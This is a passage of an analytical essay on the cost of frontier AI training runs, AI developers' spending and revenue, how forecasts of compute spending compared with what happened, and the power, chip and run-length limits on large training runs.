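Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 * (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year, to have cost slightly less. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gives the inputs for GPT-4.5: 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

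63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run costs $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three are at the high end. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but this run is unusually well documented, and the estimate of its cluster size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

Both estimates fit the older trend. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year after GPT-4, the amortised cost would be about $310 million by mid-2025, or roughly $600 million at rental prices.

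The accounts published in 2026 don't establish how much newer runs cost. Anthropic's filing gives its total compute bill, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company treats compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The commenter's hardware figures for Mythos imply about $330 million of chip value, but they are based on an assumed number of chips.

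### The final run is the smaller part

Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on research and development went to work other than final training runs. Press reports put the company's compute spending that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes this means two years, which would put actual research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for research and development, including training, at $5 billion. The final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, account for only about $500 million of this.

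These figures ultimately come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include a projection for the last quarter. The R&D total also depends on the assumed spending on research compute. It falls to $4 billion if OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute that year, and rises to $7 billion if the real amount was four times that.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong. For each company, they estimated the FLOP used to train its released models, converted this to dollars using ranges for utilisation and rental prices, and divided the result by the spending the company reported for a period starting and ending about three months earlier. The last two columns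 are calculated from their results.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Final runs | R&D compute divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that it owns. Final runs probably also account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

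The rest of the money pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that the companies never release. Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 implies that the final run uses at least a quarter of development compute, a higher share than at any of the three companies. They estimated what it took to develop one model, whereas a company's yearly total also includes basic research and early work on its next models.

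Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. If they are right, the second laboratory to train a transformative model will pay much less than the first.

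### Why GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it learns increasingly by trial and error. Until about September 2024, most developers spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's round figures, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

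OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for the necessary experiments and the post-training data. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Although the final training run for OpenAI's flagship model shrank, the company's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

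If this outside reconstruction is right, OpenAI is a clear example of a company that did not carry out the largest training run it could afford. It could have expected a larger run to work and still held off, because it had found a cheaper way to get a better model and wasn't prepared to do both at once. A forecaster who tracked only the size of final training runs would have seen a decline in 2025, even though OpenAI was spending more and its models were improving.

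Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast (tenfold every four months, on one estimate) that it would soon make up much of the total. After that, it could keep growing at that pace only if the total grew too. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship model to take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless data or training environments ran short. It also noted that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

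### Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10

GPT-4's ratio of whole-project cost to final-run compute cost is well within what Cotra assumed. Its development used about $90 million of hardware. If hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, the whole project cost $140 to $190 million, or 3.5 to 4.8 times the $40 million cost of the final run.

The later company totals are higher, even though they count only compute. For each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research compute in 2024, Z.ai spent $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. OpenAI's total was therefore 10.4 times the cost of its final runs, just outside Cotra's range, though uncertainty about its research compute means the ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 15. If staff made up even a fifth of the full cost, the ratio would rise from 10.4 to 13.

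Company totals probably overstate the ratio for a single project, since a fast-growing company is always paying for research on models it hasn't trained yet. But if 13 is right and Cotra's middle value was about 4.5, the same project budget would leave about a third as much for the final run. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the run would then become affordable a little over a year later.

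The same ratio makes a failed final run easier to afford. Repeating GPT-4.5's run would have added about 8% to OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024. A company that divides its budget this way can pay for a second or third attempt without raising more money from investors, so money limits the research before a run more than the number of attempts. Each attempt would still occupy the cluster for three to five months.

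### What the developers earn and spend

A training run costs far less than the sums that usually make headlines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion covers everything the company does, including serving around a billion users. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. That spending pays for chips and buildings that many companies will use for years.

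| What the money pays for | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| One final training run (Grok 4, 2025) | $500 million |
| One developer's R&D compute for a year (OpenAI, 2025, projected) | $9 billion |
| One developer's whole compute bill for a year (OpenAI, 2026, committed) | $50 billion |
| The industry's capital spending on AI for a year (2026) | Nearly $1 trillion |

The bottom figure is more than three times Cotra's ceiling for one run, but the top figure is about one six-hundredth of it.

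Several developers already have enough chips for much larger training runs. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 600,000. Even SpaceXAI's total is about six times the highest estimate for the size of GPT-4.5's cluster, though developers use much of their capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

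OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The company has not filed these accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron published them from a leak, and the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that the Financial Times verified them. Close to half of the costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. That is also about a third of Epoch AI's $50 billion, which supports the accounts. Applying Epoch AI's roughly even split between R&D and inference for 2025 puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year at a little over $8 billion, close to the projected $9 billion.

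The evidence on Anthropic's finances is firmer, because the company published them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing. Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in that half-year. This was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

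Anthropic's headline loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The operating loss was $693 million, and the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's compute bill went to training, research and internal use, and $2.4 billion to serving paying customers. After the costs of serving, partners' fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue, or $10.8 billion, nearly twice the $5.9 billion estimate. Revenue from models that fall well short of TAI therefore paid for research on their successors, as Cotra had thought it might.

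Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and on 18 November it sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). It was due to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, its June holdings and the sale proceeds would pay for about 400 training runs that cost as much as Grok 4's.

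### Contracts signed years ahead

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it does now. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites a New York Times tally of contracts worth up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware puts the total at $782 to $807 billion. Other counts are as low as $417 billion because they cover shorter periods or different kinds of agreement. Some of the amounts are maximums that depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

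Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is in place. More than a third of that would go to SpaceXAI under a contract for about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The other four deals, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, come to about $66 billion a year, roughly equal to Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can leave those four only if the supplier breaches the contract or fails to deliver.

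Lenders finance many of these chips before Anthropic pays any rent. Citing Bloomberg's reporting, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of the filing. Bloomberg also reported that banks were preparing a $60 billion package for Anthropic and other companies. Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone declined to comment on that package.

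Cotra's model left open who would own the hardware if one firm's cash and credit couldn't cover it. Under these arrangements, lenders and suppliers will own it as long as they expect the developer to pay the rent. Amazon and Google are also large shareholders in Anthropic and sell its models through their clouds, so some of their investment comes back to them as payment for compute. If demand fell short of expectations, the developer, its suppliers and its lenders would all be in financial trouble at the same time.

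### Whether revenue can keep up

The blogger thezvi argues for optimism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had more than 90% of it, having built one of the leading AI businesses at a net cost of less than $10 billion. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company in that position can pay for a larger research budget from sales.

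Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $16.9 billion for July to September. Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for compute in the same quarter implies that revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70. That ratio had risen earlier partly because demand grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It falls when new capacity arrives before the demand for it, a risk the company warns investors about. thezvi expects growth to pick up again after a stronger model release in the autumn, while Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its projections.

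Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that if a company buys compute for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Investors had become more nervous by the autumn. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports a worldwide sell-off in AI shares over doubts that the trillions borrowed would pay off quickly enough. But large sums were still available, as Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from shareholders at the same time and Anthropic's shares rose by more than a third on their first day.

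As a rough projection, if the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from $500 million in mid-2025, it will reach about $40 billion in mid-2030. If the developer's total R&D compute costs ten times as much as that run, it would cost $400 billion a year. Anthropic spent about 36% of its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026, and at that share the developer would need annual revenue of $1.1 trillion. Starting from Anthropic's current pace of about $68 billion a year, revenue would have to slightly more than double every year until mid-2030. Growth of 45% a quarter is much faster, at over fourfold a year, but even the slower rate would be hard to sustain until a single company earns more than a trillion dollars a year.

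Hardware could become the tighter limit. GPT-4's hardware cost about twenty times as much to buy as the training run itself. At that ratio, the hardware for a $40 billion run would cost about $800 billion, most of what the whole industry now invests in a year, although a longer run would need fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can grow for a while by taking a larger share, as companies do in Davidson's model. After that, Epoch AI argues, scaling can continue only if the whole build-out speeds up, which would take "dramatic economic changes" because investment is already nearly a trillion dollars a year.

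## Forecasts of spending compared with what happened

In the autumn of 2022, a group of experienced forecasters expected the largest AI training run of 2050 to cost about $300 million. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million in 2025. Cotra had expected a billion-dollar run that year, which was too high by a factor of two. Many of the forecasters' reasons were doubts about what companies would be willing to pay for, and spending since then has tested those doubts.

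### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on AI and other possible causes of catastrophe. They worked in teams, argued in writing and summarised their reasons. Hadshar matched three of the tournament's questions to inputs in Cotra's model. On each question, 31 or 32 superforecasters gave answers but at most six AI specialists did, so her main comparison uses the superforecasters' answers.

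| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Superforecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 to $70 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025, as revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |
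| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 3.4 |

Hadshar calculated the 8.4-year doubling time from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. At that rate, spending doubles about three times over the period, from $35 million to roughly $300 million. The most aggressive figures in the range lead to about $1 billion in 2050, the amount Cotra expected for 2025.

Some of the other gaps come from the wording of the questions. The price question used a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, and the algorithms question covered only image recognition. The spending question was closer to Cotra's input and, like her forecast, included unreleased models.

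Participants disagreed about spending largely because they used different methods. Many took the cost of current runs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas those with higher forecasts followed Cotra in asking what companies could afford. One team put current costs at about $10 million. From there, the median forecast implies growth of about 75% a year to the end of 2024 and then only 9% a year until 2050. Discussion didn't correct the low forecasts, and the experts, who had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters, lowered theirs as the tournament went on.

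### What slow spending does to the dates

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2050, down from 46%, and the median date moves to about 2090. Both changes are mostly due to slower growth in spending. The chance by 2030 falls from 8% to 3%. The most aggressive inputs put the median at about 2065, and the most conservative put it after 2100.

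The tournament's forecasts have much the same effect on a model without biological anchors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts them into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws. By default, Epoch AI assumes that spending will grow by 34 to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range is 6 to 11%. The superforecasters' inputs move the model's median from 2036 to 2065, and growth in spending again matters most. Cottier and colleagues later found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by about 140% a year since 2016, so even Epoch AI's range was below the historical rate.

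The superforecasters' own probability of TAI was far lower than either model's. They gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Taken literally, this means if the compute is affordable by 2070, there is only about a one-in-nine chance that anyone will have built TAI with it by then. They probably didn't mean that. Hadshar doubts they would accept Cotra's estimate of the compute required, and their answers were inconsistent. They gave the same event, economic growth above 15% in a year, a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100.

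### How the spending forecasts turned out

Spending had probably passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024 before the tournament ended, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 at an amortised cost of about $40 million. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out that GPT-4's cost was still unclear in October 2022. But Microsoft had announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019, so participants could have known that much larger budgets were possible. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and probably trained mostly in 2024, cost about $390 million on the middle estimate, eleven times the forecast.

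Cotra's mistakes were in the other direction. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices, but it came roughly a year later than she expected for a run of that size. A fall in technology shares in 2022 made her less confident about the billion-dollar run. If costs have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Grok 4, that run came about a year later than she forecast. She also expected the most expensive runs to stay unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out that she was right.

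Her forecast of the compute in a 2025 run was more accurate than the spending and price forecasts behind it, because their errors largely cancelled out. A billion dollars at her 2020 price buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. She had overestimated the spending by a factor of two and underestimated the compute per dollar by a factor of 2.5. With the same spending, her revised price from 2022 gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is nearly eight times too high. In 2023 Hadshar compared the revised price and the superforecasters' figure with estimates of what the chips alone deliver per dollar, and judged the revised price more accurate. But Grok 4's total cost works out at about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is closer to the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷.

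The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025, and reports a similar pattern for AI capabilities. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it reached that standard. Both groups expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

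Individual participants also did no better than a rule that extends the current trend. The institute's summary gives no score for spending, but the rule would have improved the forecast there. Starting from $10 million and assuming 2.4-fold growth a year, it puts the cost of the largest run at about $70 million by the end of 2024. That is twice the superforecasters' figure, but still far too low because the $10 million was already out of date.

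Forecasters don't always underestimate investment. In another tournament, held on the prediction site Metaculus with money at stake, participants also underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, according to an analysis Open Philanthropy published in 2023.

### The reasons for expecting little growth

Hadshar quotes the teams' reasons for forecasting low spending. Most of these reasons are claims about data, research methods or willingness to spend that can be checked against later events.

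| Reason given in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years | OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year for about $40 million |
| The trend reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, would soon exceed whole company budgets | Growth was slower than that, at about 2.4-fold a year, but did not stop |
| Meta and Google were cutting costs | The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026 |
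| Researchers had been showing off, and companies would come to their senses | Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill |
| A shortage of text would lead to smaller models that needed less compute | Compute in the largest known run grew about 200-fold between PaLM in 2022 and Grok 4 in 2025 |
| Better algorithms would offset the growth in models | GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's total research spending kept rising |
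| Total spending might rise while each experiment stayed small | Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, but they grew as well |
| Experiments of more than a few months are unwise, which limits their cost | GPT-4.5's run lasted three to five months but used 40,000 to 100,000 chips |

The arguments that companies would be unwilling to spend more fared worst. Companies did cut costs in 2022, and Cotra also took this seriously, but the cuts were a poor guide to what companies would spend once AI products began to sell. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed. Participants who expected higher spending correctly argued that AI would earn money for companies to reinvest and that wealthy rivals would compete to develop it. Some also thought that such sums might require a national or international megaproject, but private companies have reached them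 without one.

Several of the technical reasons were correct, but the conclusion about spending didn't follow from them. Developers who couldn't usefully make a training run much longer bought more chips. When better methods made OpenAI's final training run cheaper, the company spent more on other research. A forecaster who expects a technical limit to hold down spending therefore needs a reason to think companies won't pay to get around it.

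### Davidson's model with newer data

Another way to test the forecasts is to put measured growth rates into an old model and see how far the dates move. John Crox did this for Davidson's model in 2025, and Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten used the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain why Cotra's date was so late.

The first of Crox's two changes was to replace Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's, under which training compute grows at least fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the forecast date of full automation moves from 2040 to late 2034.

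The second change was to the amount of compute required. Crox judged that AI systems from late 2024 could automate 1–10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so Crox could use his estimate for existing systems to work out the requirement for full automation. This lowered it from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The two changes together give a date of late 2028. Crox also produced aggressive, central and conservative scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. His headline date of 2030 is their mean.

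Recalculating the model with Epoch AI's numbers alone moves its forecast six years earlier, to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander writes. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on Crox's estimates of how much research AI could already automate. He admits these are hard to ground in data, so that part of the shift is not evidence about whether companies spend or research faster than forecasters thought. Crox also conceded that he had probably made the data centres too cheap. He had assumed a single training run would take around half of a company's compute budget, but GPT-4.5 took closer to 5% of OpenAI's.

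### Two sets of growth figures

Alexander puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts. His 10.7 is close to Crox's 12. Both estimates include threefold growth from algorithms, and they differ only in the growth of physical compute, which Alexander puts at 3.6-fold and Crox at fourfold.

The two figures for what forecasters expected, 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold growth a year, are harder to reconcile. Cotra's rates from 2025 multiply to about 2.5, as do Davidson's original settings. Alexander, who gives 3.6, also reports that the forecasters expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year. A total of 3.6-fold would then require physical compute to grow 2.8-fold a year, but Cotra's rates for spending and prices give only 1.9-fold. Since 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth of physical compute, he may have copied it into the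 wrong place. Gaining four orders of magnitude takes ten years at 2.5-fold a year, seven at 3.6-fold and about four at either of the measured rates.

### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander finds the forecasts of spending and chip prices "pretty close", and credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. This is a fair description of Cotra's forecast for the level of spending in 2025, but she expected spending to quadruple every year until then, which was too fast. She expected it to grow by only about 40% a year after 2025. It is too early to score that rate, though it is far below the 140% a year of the recent past.

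Alexander adds that both forecasters ignored the length of training runs. This matters if willingness to spend means money for chips and buildings, because the same chips do more computation in a longer run. But Cotra's omission is smaller than it looks, because her spending figure covers the use of chips and so already includes the higher cost of a longer run.

The forecast of algorithmic progress was much further off. In Alexander's figures, efficiency improved by 200% a year, while Cotra had forecast 30%. Her main source, the OpenAI study of image classifiers, had measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, and its result works out to about 68% a year. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so most of the low-effort improvements had already happened. On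 a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the error came from the OpenAI study and the rest from Cotra assuming an even slower rate.

The model accounts for research competence through algorithmic progress. The forecast rate of algorithmic progress was far too low, whereas a critic who thinks forecasters overrate what organisations can do would expect it to have been too high. This evidence concerns the whole field rather than any one company, and it comes from existing language models, not from attempts at TAI.

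The table estimates how much each error matters. It starts from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and gives the year when a run reaches 3 × 10³⁴, the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It leaves out algorithmic gains before 2025, and including them would make every date somewhat earlier.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 2045 |
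| Cotra's, with measured growth in algorithms | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Cotra's, with measured growth in physical compute | 4.8-fold | 2037 |
| Both measured rates | 10.8-fold | 2033 |

Alexander claims that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, and the second row roughly supports this. But correcting only the estimate of compute growth moves the forecast nearly as far, if the recent trend continues.

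Cotra's model made little allowance for errors like these. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that it was overconfident because it treated the rates of change in prices and algorithms as single values instead of ranges. Readers could change any input and see the result, as Cotra did for Filan, but the published probability of about 8% by 2030 did not account for the chance that compute and algorithms would both improve faster than she assumed.

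### How much of the spending path companies have tested

Companies have so far been willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run when each new model brings in more revenue than the last. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the cost of the largest known run rose from $40 million to $500 million. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of the way from $40 million to the $100 billion that Cotra expects a company to spend in 2040. The last row of the table above would require a single run costing about $350 billion by the end of 2032, close to her ceiling of 1% of GDP.

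No company has trained a transformative system, and none is known to have spent tens of billions of dollars on one run and failed. The record therefore doesn't show how investors would react to such a failure, or whether staff who can train a model like Grok 4 could also train a transformative one. In the near term, growth in the cost of a run could slow by more than half and still match Cotra's curve. Her model assumes a run of about $5.7 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 60% a year from $500 million in 2025.

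## Engineering limits on large runs, calculated and recorded

A company that has the money for a training run must still decide how long the run should last, find enough chips and electricity, and keep the machines working until the end. Engineers can calculate some of these limits in advance, but others show up only in the records of real runs.

### Why a run has a best length

Running the same chips for longer is the simplest way to get more computation out of them, but a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when an earlier start stops paying. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, so its total compute is proportional to

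L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If only hardware improves, at their assumed rate of 0.281 (a doubling every two and a half years), the best length is 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait if the developer has to fix the training method at the start. Adding a rate of 0.541 for algorithms shortens the best length to 1.22 years, which is their headline figure of 14–15 months.

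The 0.541 came from the same study of image classifiers that misled Cotra about algorithmic progress. In 2025 Epoch AI replaced it with threefold progress a year and assumed that hardware improves 1.35-fold:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the fourfold rate that Amodei guesses, the formula gives about seven.

Epoch AI also found, from 38 large language models, that frontier training runs had been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If compute now grows fivefold a year, a factor of 1.4 accounts for closer to a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth drops to about 3.6-fold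 unless developers add chips faster.

A growing budget is another reason to delay a run, but Epoch AI left it out in 2025 because developers can probably add new chips during a run. A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 suggests that budgets still matter, because the added chips have to use the method chosen at the start. A developer who expects most of its chips to arrive late should therefore start later. With the 2022 growth rates, this shortens the best run length from 14.6 months to 10.2. With the 2025 rates and spending growth of 2.4-fold a year, the same formula gives about seven months.

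Developers can still change parts of the method after a run starts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs lasting months in which engineers keep changing the code, the mix of data and sometimes the algorithm. Being able to change more during a run reduces what a developer loses by starting early.

None of these figures is a hard limit, because the curve is quite flat near its peak. A run half the best length still gets 82% of the maximum effective compute, and GPT-4.5's run of three to five months would have got roughly 67 to 90% of it. But nobody has a good reason to train one model for a decade, so most of the extra compute has to come from using more chips at once.

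### Power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the physical supply would probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and 5,000 times that used for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family.

The power calculation starts from Llama's 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

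27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Epoch AI thought a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A network of sites across the United States could have 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips, and companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But transmission lines take about ten years to build, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

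Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, from April 2025, in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial facility uses that much power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* gives about 5 gigawatts as the total capacity of American AI data centres at the time, which is less than a single run in 2030 might need.

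A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one laboratory can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024 the main constraints on chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since that year's H100s would take up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of their generation.

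By late 2026, supply was growing at roughly the pace this requires. Epoch AI reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock grows at the same rate and a third of it goes to training, the company could use 20 million H100 equivalents for one run in the autumn of 2029. Memory and construction are still bottlenecks. Construction of a new gigawatt-scale data centre has to start by 2027 for a developer to train in it in 2029.

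Growth of 2.6-fold a year is still well below the fivefold yearly growth in compute used for the largest runs. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer and giving each run a larger share of their chips. If growth in the largest runs eventually falls to 2.6-fold and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute will grow about eightfold a year instead of fifteenfold. Another four orders of magnitude would then take 4.5 years instead of 3.4.

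*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the slowdown will be much sharper, mainly because funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

### Communication between chips

A training run can use millions of chips only if they can work on the same model. They process a batch of text in parallel, combine their results, adjust the parameters and go on to the next batch. Each batch can start only after the previous one finishes, so the amount of data the chips exchange and the delay in exchanging it can both limit the run.

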